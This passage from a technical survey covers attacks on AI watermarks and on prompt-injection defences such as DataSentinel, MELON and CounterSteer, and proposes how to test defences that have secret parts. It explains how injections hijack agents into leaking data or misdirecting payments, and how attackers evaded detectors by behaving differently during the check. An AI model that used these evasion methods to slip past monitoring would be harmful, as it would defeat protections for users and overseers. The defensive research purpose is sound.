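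Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested one of the four watermarks, the green-list design. They checked quality differently, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that their low rates are due more to the use of random changes than to the security of the watermarks.

### Newer attacks and a positive result

Recent attacks on image watermarks need even less information. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) added a second watermark to images that already had one, which reliably suppressed the first. They tried 96 combinations of image collections and watermarks. When they identified the existing watermark and then chose the second to suit it, the share of hidden bits that the detector read correctly fell by 25 to 48 percent. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) describes a program that starts with a single image and uses stand-in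 detectors to plan its changes. The program removed the marks of 11 systems with a 94.8 percent success rate, without querying the real detectors.

Some image generators hide a watermark in an internal representation of the picture, and the detector has to reconstruct that representation from the pixels. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) shows that this reconstruction magnifies small changes to the pixels. Using components that do not magnify these changes would make the generated pictures less varied.

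A stronger guarantee is possible against more limited attackers. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that an image watermark resists removal by attackers who can send batches of queries to the detector. A central step in the proof shows that neither the watermarked images nor the detector's answers reveal anything about the scheme's random set of directions. The analysis treats each query as a watermarked image plus a change of a certain size. The attackers in *Watermarks in the Sand* may change anything as long as quality holds up, and that paper expressly leaves open whether a watermark can resist attackers who must stay close to the original.

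All these attacks erase a mark. An attacker may instead want to forge one, for example to make it look as if a company's model wrote an offensive text. A forger has to produce text that fits the key, which an attacker erasing a mark can ignore. Zhang and colleagues mention a scheme that embeds a digital signature in the text. Forging that mark should be as hard as forging the signature, but an attacker could still erase it with random changes. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) notes that benchmarks for comparing watermarks measure only erasure, so a good result is not evidence that a watermark resists forgery.

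### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. They give all three terms special meanings.

The watermark is in the model, not its output. The owner trains a classifier and prepares secret test questions that look like ordinary data. A thief with limited computing power will get too many of the questions wrong, even after trying to remove the watermark. Someone with more computing power who trains a classifier independently can answer them well, and so is not wrongly accused of theft.

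A defence is a classifier that can also raise an alarm. It must either label most of the attacker's inputs correctly or raise the alarm, and it must not raise the alarm for ordinary data. In a transferable attack, the attacker's inputs look like ordinary data but cause too many errors in every classifier that someone with the same resources could build.

To state the theorem exactly, let ε be an error rate below one half, and let S be the size of a circuit that can learn the task to that error rate with high probability. Circuit size is a measure of computing resources. Let s be any size that grows more slowly than √S/log S. At least one of these then exists:

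| | Resources of the party that succeeds | Resources of the opponent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | s | The opponent gets more than 2ε of the questions wrong |
| Defence | on the order of S | s | The classifier gets at most 7ε wrong or raises the alarm |
| Transferable attack | S | S | The opponent gets more than 2ε wrong |

In the first two cases, the successful party needs far more resources than the opponent. For example, if S is a trillion, √S is a million. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender should plan for a computing budget of about the square of the attacker's.

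The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner who writes test questions and a thief who tries to answer them without being caught. If the thief has a good enough strategy, a defender can run it on incoming questions and report an attack if the strategy detects one or if its answers differ too often from the classifier's. If the thief has no such strategy, the owner's questions are hard to answer. They form a watermark if someone with resources S could answer them after training independently, and a transferable attack otherwise.

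A task can have more than one of the three, and the theorem does not identify which. Some simple tasks, for example, have both a watermark and a defence. The formal version holds only for a certain proportion of input sizes, so the outcome may not be the same at every size. The theorem also covers only classification, so it does not settle whether a watermark in generated text can last.

To show that transferable attacks are possible, Głuch and colleagues constructed a task in which a hidden line divides the points on a circle into two classes. Half the questions are encrypted in a way that lets anyone compute with them without reading them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and encrypts a point very close to it. The defender can't tell this question from any other encrypted one, and would need far more data than the attacker to place the line precisely enough to answer it. With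 ε at 1 percent, the defender gets about 5 percent of the questions wrong. The example technically falls outside the main theorem because an encrypted question has many correct encrypted answers instead of a single label.

Transferable attacks of this kind require computational hardness. Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with such an attack also provides two sets of data that differ substantially but can't be told apart by anyone with limited resources, a basic ingredient of cryptography. Tasks with sufficiently simple rules have no such attacks, and a defence exists for them even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

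## 2024 to 2026: secret checks in language-model defences

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one continuous text. An assistant that summarises web pages, for example, sends the model a request to summarise followed by the page. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it may obey an instruction someone has hidden in the page. The danger is greater when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a mailbox or a bank account. A hidden instruction can then make it send private files to a stranger or pay the wrong person.

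Some designers have tried to detect prompt injections with a check that has a secret part. Most of the successful attacks on these checks did not target the secret.

### A key that the model must repeat

Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in 2022, uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as an alarm. Before a suspect text reaches the main model, a second model receives an order to repeat a random string, the secret key, and to ignore whatever follows. The suspect text comes next. If it is harmless, the second model repeats the key. If it contains an injection, the second model will often obey that instead, and the key will be missing from its answer. With k for the key, x for the suspect text and g for the second model, the rule is:

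flag x if k does not appear in g("repeat k and ignore the following text" + x)

The key has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could arrange for it to appear in the answer anyway.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) report in *DataSentinel* that an ordinary model used as the detector wrongly flagged up to 10 percent of clean texts and missed up to 21 percent of injections from one optimised attack. They therefore trained a detector to follow injected instructions more readily than a normal model does, so that it would fail to repeat the key more often when a text contained an injection. The training alternates between two steps. The first searches for text that gets past the current detector and also hijacks the main model. The second adjusts the detector so that it no longer repeats the key for such texts but still does for clean ones. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics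 processor.

Liu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who has the weights of both models and knows the wording of the order. The attacker lacks only the key, which is seven random characters long. If all seven are capital letters, there are about 8 billion possible keys.

In the main tests, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of clean texts and missed at most 7 percent of injections from nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack with surrogate keys. It optimises a text to make the detector repeat whatever key it receives, drawing a new random key at each of 50 steps. The injected task was always sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). DataSentinel missed at most 6 percent of these attacks for six of the main model's seven intended tasks.

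The seventh task was sentiment analysis itself, and there the method missed 87 percent of attacks. If an application already sorts reviews into positive and negative, an attacker who wants a wrong verdict can use misleading data instead of an injected instruction, which makes the attack an ordinary adversarial example. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

DataSentinel has a more basic weakness. Its detector reads the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt, so an attacker can pass the check without knowing the key, as long as the detector still repeats it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes injections that take effect during the real task but not during the check. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5 percent, and the injections hijacked the main model up to 88 percent of the time. The attack didn't need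 the models' weights or any optimisation.

The special training made this attack easier, because a detector that readily obeys injected text will also obey text that leads it to pass the check. Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks based on a similar idea, and DataSentinel had caught both. The designers of the trapdoor defence that Carlini broke had also tested roughly the right idea without finding a version that worked.

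In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described another attack on DataSentinel in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack texts. The main model had to do either sentiment analysis or spam detection, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. The hijacked model reached over 80 percent accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, about as high as without the defence. Guessing would be right about half the time if each task's two possible answers were equally common. The attack got past the detector in every case.

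The successful text that Nasr and colleagues give as an example redefines the assigned task instead of openly contradicting it. DataSentinel checks for a competing instruction, and this text hardly looks like one.

Both attacks bypassed the defence without recovering the key or finding another string that worked in its place. The detector itself produced the real key, as the check requires, so a longer key or a new key for every text would not have helped.

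### A second run under a dummy prompt

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an injection into an agent has succeeded. When one does, the agent's next action depends mainly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request, so MELON runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved material but a different request.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's agenda, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the user's bank details to an outsider. In the normal run, the agent reads the calendar and prepares the email. MELON then runs the agent again on the same calendar text, but replaces the user's request with a dummy prompt that asks for a summary of the material and tells the agent to carry out any instructions in it. If the agent prepares the same email, the user's request can't have been the cause, and MELON stops the agent before it sends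 anything.

The second run has no user task to finish, so it may follow the injection earlier than the normal run does. MELON therefore keeps a list of all the tool calls in the second run and compares every new call in the normal run with that list. It ignores the rest of the agent's replies, because these can differ even when both runs follow the same injection. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole replies instead, the success rate of one attack on an agent using GPT-4o rose from 0.95 to 17.33 percent.

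They tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases for agents that handle banking, travel, chat and office work. The figures are averages over four standard attacks:

| Model | Attack success without a defence | With MELON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50% | 1.27% |

MELON roughly doubles the number of calls to the model. It also reduced the GPT-4o agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 68 percent.

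The wording of the dummy prompt made little difference to these results. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions, including requests to translate the material or check its grammar, and the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95 and 1.43 percent. An owner could therefore change the prompt regularly without weakening the defence much.

Some standard attacks evaded MELON without adaptation. In 48 of the 66 such cases that Zhu and colleagues examined, the attacker's goal needed only a written reply, such as advice to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it had nothing to check. In another ten, the normal run used information that the agent had already retrieved, while the second run fetched it again, so the calls did not match.

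Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses n different dummy prompts and averages the similarity between the runs. Let μ be the expected similarity when an injection has succeeded, and θ the threshold for raising the alarm. If μ is greater than θ, then

probability of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 dummy prompts, this is exp(−8), or about one in 3,000. But μ depends on the attacker's text. If that text works under the user's request but does nothing under most dummy prompts, μ falls below θ and the guarantee no longer applies. Adding more dummy prompts then makes a miss more likely, because the average settles closer to μ, which is now below the threshold.

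Nasr and colleagues found such texts with a search that repeatedly keeps the most successful texts and has a language model vary them. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defence. By chance, it had found texts that caused the harmful tool calls only in the run with the user's real request. Given the MELON paper and code, the search soon produced texts designed to distinguish between the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 percent. People in a public competition also produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

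Keeping the design and the dummy prompt secret therefore lowered the success rate of this attacker, who had ample computing power, by at most about 19 percentage points. The attack that succeeded 76 percent of the time is a clear bypass, since the attacker did not know there was a dummy prompt. With full knowledge, the attacker did have the secret, but used it to tell when the check was running.

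An attacker who wants that knowledge may be able to get it with little effort. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers asked AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to break the defences DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants read the defences' code, found hidden prompts and assumptions in it, and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent. Anyone who can read the source code can read a fixed dummy prompt stored in it. A key that the system draws at random for each check would not be in the code, but the code would still show how the check works.

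### Giving the attacker the hidden vector

A designer can measure how much a defence depends on secrecy by giving the attacker the secret. Russinovich (2026) did this in *CounterSteer*, with a defence that changes a model's internal state while the model reads. CounterSteer has no key, but an attacker might want to know its steering vector, a fixed list of numbers.

To find the vector, Russinovich compared pairs of episodes, one in which a model followed an injected instruction and one in which it resisted. The average difference between the model's activations in the two cases gives a direction, d. He then tested whether d influences the model's behaviour or merely correlates with it. He required that subtracting d make the model follow fewer injected instructions, and on four of the five models he also confirmed that adding d made it follow more.

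In use, CounterSteer changes the activations h of every token that comes from a tool, such as an email or a web page, at a few layers of the network:

h′ = |h| · (h − c·d) / |h − c·d|

The constant c sets the strength of the change. The rest of the formula restores the original length of h, so only its direction changes. CounterSteer treats all retrieved text this way without classifying any of it as suspicious, so an attacker has no classification to change. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success rates from 10–49 percent to 0.6–7.9 percent, depending on the model. The models still completed 93 to 100 percent as many ordinary tasks as before.

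Russinovich's threat model assumes that the attacker can know everything, including the vector, which he published. In one test, the attacker rebuilt the vector by following the published method, and the result pointed in almost the same direction as the original (cosine similarity of about 0.975). In another, the attacker received the exact vector and its strength. In both tests, the attacker used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search that won the 2023 trojan competition, to look for a string of tokens that, when added to an injection, would make the model gpt-oss-20b use a tool of the attacker's choice.

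| Attack | Successes without a defence | Successes against CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 26 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Added text optimised with the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Added text optimised with the rebuilt vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Knowing the exact vector raised the number of successes from one to two, which could easily be chance. The defence did not depend on keeping the vector secret, at least for this attack.

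The sample is too small to show that the risk is low. Two successes out of 52 is 3.8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, an experiment of this size would produce two or fewer successes about one time in ten. Plain injection failed in half of the cases even without a defence, so CounterSteer had little to prevent in many cases. The test with the rebuilt vector provides even weaker evidence, because only 12 of the 16 planned cases finished.

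The attack may also have been weak. The optimised text did slightly worse than plain injection on the undefended model, and Russinovich ran the search only once for each case. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over whole texts instead. Russinovich's attempt on a second model, Qwen3-30B, was inconclusive, and he does not count it as evidence of robustness.

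Attacks that searched for better wording were more effective, and they did not use the vector. One rewrote its injections in response to the defended agent's behaviour. After six rounds, it succeeded 17.5 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67.3 percent without the defence.

CounterSteer was weakest when the attacker wanted to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases, and at least one wording succeeded in 13 of them, compared with all 18 without the defence. He had built the vector mainly from injections that claimed authority, but some of the most effective wordings were mild corrections that made no such claim. When the goal was to make the agent use a different tool, the same kind of search succeeded in only three of 18 cases.

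Russinovich also gave the attacker the exact vector for this weaker case, and only one of 52 attempts succeeded. He does not find this reassuring, because the search was designed to make the model act immediately, whereas in all 306 real successes he examined, the model had reasoned first. A second version of the search allowed for this but mostly failed to find suitable text. The attacker with the secret did worse than the one who only varied the wording, probably because the search was designed to produce the wrong behaviour.

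## How a defence with a secret part should be tested

Researchers disagree about how much a tester should tell the attacker. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and are among those who would disclose everything about the defence except a true key. They see no reason to test against an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists, since stopping that attacker is the bare minimum.

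Others argue that real attackers rarely know so much. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) calls attacks with full access unrealistic against most working systems, because companies guard their models' weights and can limit queries. If secrecy makes attacks slower or less reliable, a test that gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence will understate the protection users get in practice.

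Each side can now cite a game-theoretic study, but the two studies are about different kinds of secrecy.

### Hiding whether a model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues studied attackers who make an adversarial example on a surrogate model and then have one try at the target. The defender could hide only whether the target was an ordinary image classifier or one built to resist such attacks. The researchers tested nine attacks using 181 public models, 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets.

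Attackers did better when the surrogate was of the same kind as the target. On CIFAR-10, ordinary targets mislabelled an average of 77 percent of pictures when the surrogate was also ordinary, but only 27 percent when it was a typical resistant model. Resistant targets mislabelled 12 percent of pictures with no attack, 15 percent when the attack used ordinary surrogates, and 21 percent when it used the resistant one.

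Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and the defender chooses a target. For an attack called VNI-FGSM, the average error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Ordinary target | Resistant target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Resistant surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the target is resistant, the attacker will use a resistant surrogate, and the error rate will be 36.41 percent. The defender can do slightly better by secretly using an ordinary model at random 21.53 percent of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07 percent whether the attacker uses a resistant or an ordinary surrogate, so concealment lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

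Concealment helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, concealment helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Even these gains do not require a secret design. The defender can publish the whole scheme, including the figure of 21.53 percent, and hide only the result of each random draw. The attacker still gets 36.07 percent with either surrogate, so publishing the scheme doesn't help them. The result of a draw is fresh randomness, which Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep secret. Fenaux and colleagues exclude a published random scheme by assuming that a defender who is open about the choice must commit to one kind of model.

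The defender should make a new draw for every picture. If the defender draws only once, when installing the model, an attacker who can send a few dozen test pictures could probably work out which kind of model is running.

### Who finds the flaws first

Park and Park model an earlier stage, when people are still looking for flaws. Each person chooses one system to examine. Some are security researchers, who report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and others are criminals, who exploit or sell them. Nothing deters people from examining an open system, but examining a closed one takes extra effort or carries a risk, for example because there is no documentation or the owner threatens to sue. More skilled people are more likely to find a flaw first, and the two groups are equally skilled. Criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers do.

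Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to a researcher, and examining the closed system costs 4. Researchers stay with the open system because they would lose money on the closed one even if they found a flaw. A criminal who competes with one equally skilled rival on the open system wins half the time and so earns 5 on average. A criminal who has the closed system to himself earns 10 − 4 = 6. So only criminals examine the closed system, and one of them will find any flaw in it.

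If the cost rises to 6, the closed system is worth only 4 to a criminal, and nobody examines it. Park and Park acknowledge this exception. In their two-person model, they prove the result only when a flaw is worth at least twice as much to a criminal as the examination costs. They consider very high costs unrealistic because people have long found flaws in closed products.

Park and Park prove that criminals are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one, if enough people are searching and criminals are more likely to have the largest rewards. They also calculate cautious upper limits on how many people are needed when a fifth of them are criminals. If criminals gain twice as much as researchers on average, the limit is 6 to 28 people, depending on the cost and on how much skill matters. If criminals gain only about 5 percent more, the limit can reach 4,303.

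The proof is less convincing for a defence that few people care about, such as a filter at a small company, because publishing the design may not attract any researchers. The proof also assumes that at least some researchers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park say that if everyone faced a small cost, the result could fail for very large numbers of people, although they expect it to hold for realistic numbers.

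Park and Park also leave out what happens after someone finds a flaw. They count a system as more secure if a researcher is likely to find its flaws first, but users remain exposed until the owner releases a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves less time to fix it. Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their result if it makes reporting flaws less rewarding and exploiting them more rewarding. They may be right about who finds flaws first, but a researcher's discovery doesn't help users if criminals exploit the flaw before the fix arrives.

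Fenaux and colleagues consider a single attack on a finished model that nobody examines or repairs. Park and Park consider a long search for flaws and do not measure how well any attack works. A company can follow both studies' advice by publishing its design, inviting researchers to examine it and keeping each random draw secret. Neither study supports testing a defence only against attackers who don't know how it works. Even the attacker in the study that favours concealment knows every option the defender has and how often the defender should use each one.

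### Measuring what secrecy contributes

A tester can settle much of the dispute by measuring how much the secret helps. The tester should first state the attacker's goal as something the attacker would benefit from, such as "a banned picture gets past the filter" or "the assistant sends money to the wrong account", because a defence can fail regularly even if nobody can recover its secret. The tester should also state what counts as success and what the attacker may do, so that an experiment could disprove a claim that the defence is secure.

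The tester then tries to reach that goal under three conditions: without the secret, with surrogates built from secrets of the attacker's own choosing, and with the real secret. Let a₀ be the success rate of the best attack that does not use the real secret, and a₁ the success rate of the best attack by someone who has it. Then

contribution of secrecy = a₁ − a₀

protection without secrecy = 1 − a₁

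For the prompt-injection check MELON, a₀ was 76 percent and a₁ was 95 percent, so the rest of the defence stopped only 5 percent of attacks. Reporting both success rates lets readers who expect the secret to leak use a₁ and those who expect it to stay hidden use a₀.

A large difference may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough without the secret. If a₀ is larger than a₁, the attack with the secret was badly designed, because an attacker who has the secret can always ignore it. This happened with CounterSteer, where the attacker with the exact vector did worse than one who only varied the wording.

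Testers can build surrogates to measure how far an attacker could get by knowing only the design. Carlini and colleagues advise making the surrogate as similar to the target as possible and using adversarial examples that it mislabels with high confidence. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the best of nine attacks made resistant CIFAR-10 models mislabel 16.89 percent of pictures when the surrogates were all ordinary models. The figure rose to 29.47 percent with resistant surrogates. A tester who used only ordinary surrogates would have underestimated the attack by more than 12 percentage points, far more than the defender could gain by hiding which kind of model was running.

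The surrogate did not have to be especially resistant. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten resistant models of very different strength and found no strong link between how resistant a model was and how useful it was as a surrogate.

### Looking for substitutes and bypasses

Guessing keys is a weak test, even with many guesses. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure. The same odds apply to guessing keys if one key in a billion works. An attacker with any kind of feedback can search far more efficiently than by guessing at random.

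The tester should therefore train a substitute directly for the attacker's goal and allow it to take any form, including forms that no real key could produce. Parametric Bypass Approximation did this for scrambled image classifiers and broke one that had withstood guessed keys. The substitute may make errors if the attacker's goal tolerates them. For example, a locked chip with an approximate key may be good enough for a pirate, so the tester should state an acceptable error rate and look for any key that meets it. Finally, the tester must measure success at the attacker's goal on the real system, because a substitute can work well on ordinary inputs and still be useless for an attack.

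Next, the tester looks for a bypass by listing every route to the goal and checking which ones avoid the secret part. People are often better at this than programs. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues held a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, their automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every task. The researchers recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence in the system and advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand.

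Some successful attacks break rules that the designer set. If the designer claims only that a classifier withstands small changes to a picture, fooling it with a large change does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues still consider such attacks useful, because they may show that the defence has limited practical value. The tester should report them separately from attacks that followed the rules.

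### Queries and computing time

An attack's success rate means little unless the report also gives the number of queries and the computing time the attack used. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that did best in the 2023 trojan competition, normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. A tester who allows only 1,000 queries rules out this attack. The limit is fair if the real system also enforces it and an attacker can't get around it by opening more accounts.

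The best way to report an attack's success rate is to repeat the attack with several budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker with more steps can achieve.

The tester should also vary how much the system reveals in each answer. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters designed to detect prompt injections, with access to each filter's decision and confidence score. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth. A deployed filter might reveal only whether it blocked the text, which could slow the attacker's search.

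An attack may also fail because of a programming mistake. Carlini and colleagues advise running a new attack on defences already known to be broken, and on a copy of the target with the defence removed. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

Designers sometimes argue that a defence is secure because attacking it takes a lot of computing time. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument when an attack would need more computation than current technology can provide. But they say a defence should not count as secure on these grounds if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

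An attack that takes three days on one graphics processor might take under three hours on 30. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^16 years, even with a million processors each testing a billion keys per second. Adding one bit to the key doubles that time and makes almost no extra work for the defender. The three-day attack also often produces something reusable, such as a trained substitute that works on every later input.

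The amount of computation an attack needs can still deter attackers when they have little to gain. A designer can honestly write that the best known attack takes three days on one processor, as long as the report does not describe the defence as computationally secure.

### When a tester may withhold the key

An attacker who has the private key of a signature scheme can forge every signature, so a₁ is 100 percent. This is acceptable because the scheme exists to make forgery infeasible without the key, and a₀ stays close to zero even when the attacker can request signatures on messages of their choice. A tester can reasonably keep the key secret and judge the scheme by a₀.

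For other defences, the designer has to show that the secret is easy to replace and that queries reveal nothing about it, the two conditions set by Carlini and colleagues. Easy replacement limits the damage from a leak, but if queries reveal the secret, an attacker could learn the new one in the same way as the old one.

AprilPyone and Kiya cited both conditions when they withheld the key to their block-scrambling classifiers, arguing that the owner can replace the key by retraining and that an attacker can't extract it from the model or the training data. Generating a new random key takes a fraction of a second, but retraining the classifier to use it takes much longer. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier for 200 passes over 50,000 pictures, and their ImageNet classifier, which started from trained weights, for 15 passes over 1.28 million. An owner could retrain after a leak, but probably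 not every hour.

AprilPyone and Kiya did not test the second condition. Their attackers never queried a system that held the correct key, so the results could not show whether queries leak anything about that key.

Even a key that meets both conditions does not help if an attacker can train a substitute for it. A tester should therefore withhold a key only after giving the attacker everything else that may leak and searching seriously for substitutes.

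### A defence whose designers reported its failure

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, tested their own defence in this way and reported that it failed. They studied an attacker who shares a programmable chip with someone else's image classifier. The attacker measures small changes in the chip's voltage, which reveal roughly how many 1s are in the binary form of each pixel value. The attacker then uses a second classifier to try to identify what the picture shows, based on these counts.

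The defence replaces each pixel value with another that has a different number of 1s in binary. Neighbouring values can differ greatly in this count, since 127 has seven 1s and 128 has only one. A fixed table lists the replacements, which may change a pixel's brightness by up to 30, 60 or 90 of the 256 levels.

The first results favoured the defence. Etim and colleagues measured six high-contrast pictures on a real chip and gave the measurements to seven trained models. Without the defence, the models gave 16 correct answers out of 42. When the defence made its smallest changes to brightness, they gave six.

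They then simulated the attack on 50,000 pictures, and most of the benefit disappeared. One attacker's accuracy fell only from 63.6 to 60.6 percent with the smallest changes. The defence did much more harm to its owner, whose classifier used the same type of network and fell in accuracy from 72.4 to 28.5 percent.

These attackers had trained only on unprotected pictures, as if they did not know about the defence. Anyone can rebuild the table from the published rule, so Etim and colleagues also retrained each attacker on protected pictures. With the largest changes to brightness, one attacker's accuracy rose from 45.5 to 56.5 percent, so 11 points of the defence's apparent protection had come from the attacker's ignorance. The retrained attacker recognised protected pictures better than the owner's classifier of the same type, which labelled only 23.5 percent of them correctly.

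The other four attackers gained between 1.8 and 5.6 points at this setting. With smaller changes to brightness, retraining helped three of the five attackers and hurt the other two by up to 3.2 points. An attacker could avoid that loss by keeping the original model. The retraining lasted only three passes over the data, so an attacker who retrained for longer might do better.

Etim and colleagues reported all of this, including the damage to the owner's classifier, and wrote that they do not claim security against an adaptive attacker. They suggest changing the replacements at random for each picture, which would give the defence a secret that an attacker can't train against in advance, but they have not shown that this would work. The large test assumes that the attacker reads the number of 1s in every pixel exactly. Real measurements are noisier and took about 33 minutes per picture, and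 cloud companies such as Amazon do not yet let customers share these chips.

### A hypothetical test report

Suppose a company filters uploaded pictures with a classifier that scrambles each one using a secret 64-bit key. The attacker wants to get a banned picture past the filter and may change each colour value by at most 8/255. The tester uses the same 400 banned pictures in every test, all of which the filter catches when unaltered. The attacker always knows the design.

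| What else the attacker has | Attack | Pictures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard attack that ignores the scrambling | 12 (3%) |
| Nothing | Surrogates trained with the attacker's own keys | 72 (18%) |
| Access to the filter | 1,000 queries per picture | 36 (9%) |
| Access to the filter | 50,000 queries per picture | 164 (41%) |
| The weights | Trained substitute for the scrambling step | 248 (62%) |
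| The weights and the key | Attack using the real key | 272 (68%) |
| Nothing | Pasting the banned picture into a larger one, which breaks the limit on changes | 312 (78%) |

The company could truthfully announce that nobody recovered the key, but this would not show whether the filter works. It would be wrong to write that only 3 percent of attacks succeed without the key, because the table shows that 62 percent do when the attacker has the weights.

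The report does not show that the key still helps if the weights leak, because using the real key raised the attack's success rate by only 6 points. If the two tests had used separate samples of 400 pictures, a difference of up to about 6.6 points could easily be due to chance. Since both tests used the same pictures, the tester could get a clearer answer by counting the pictures on which only one of the two attacks worked.

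The numbers do support a narrower claim. If the weights and the key stay secret, and the company reliably stops anyone from sending more than 1,000 queries per picture, an attacker who tries both the surrogates and the queries would succeed on between 18 and 27 percent of the test pictures, depending on how many pictures both attacks succeed on. An attack that combines the two methods, for example by using the surrogate to choose its queries, might do better.

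If the company can't enforce the limit, the success rate is at least 41 percent. It rose steeply between 1,000 and 50,000 queries, and the report gives no reason to think it would stop rising beyond that.

The pasted pictures exceed the limit of 8/255, so they do not refute any claim about small changes. But 78 percent of them get through the filter, however long the key is, by a method that needs no key, weights or computing time. The company therefore can't tell its customers that the filter keeps out banned pictures.
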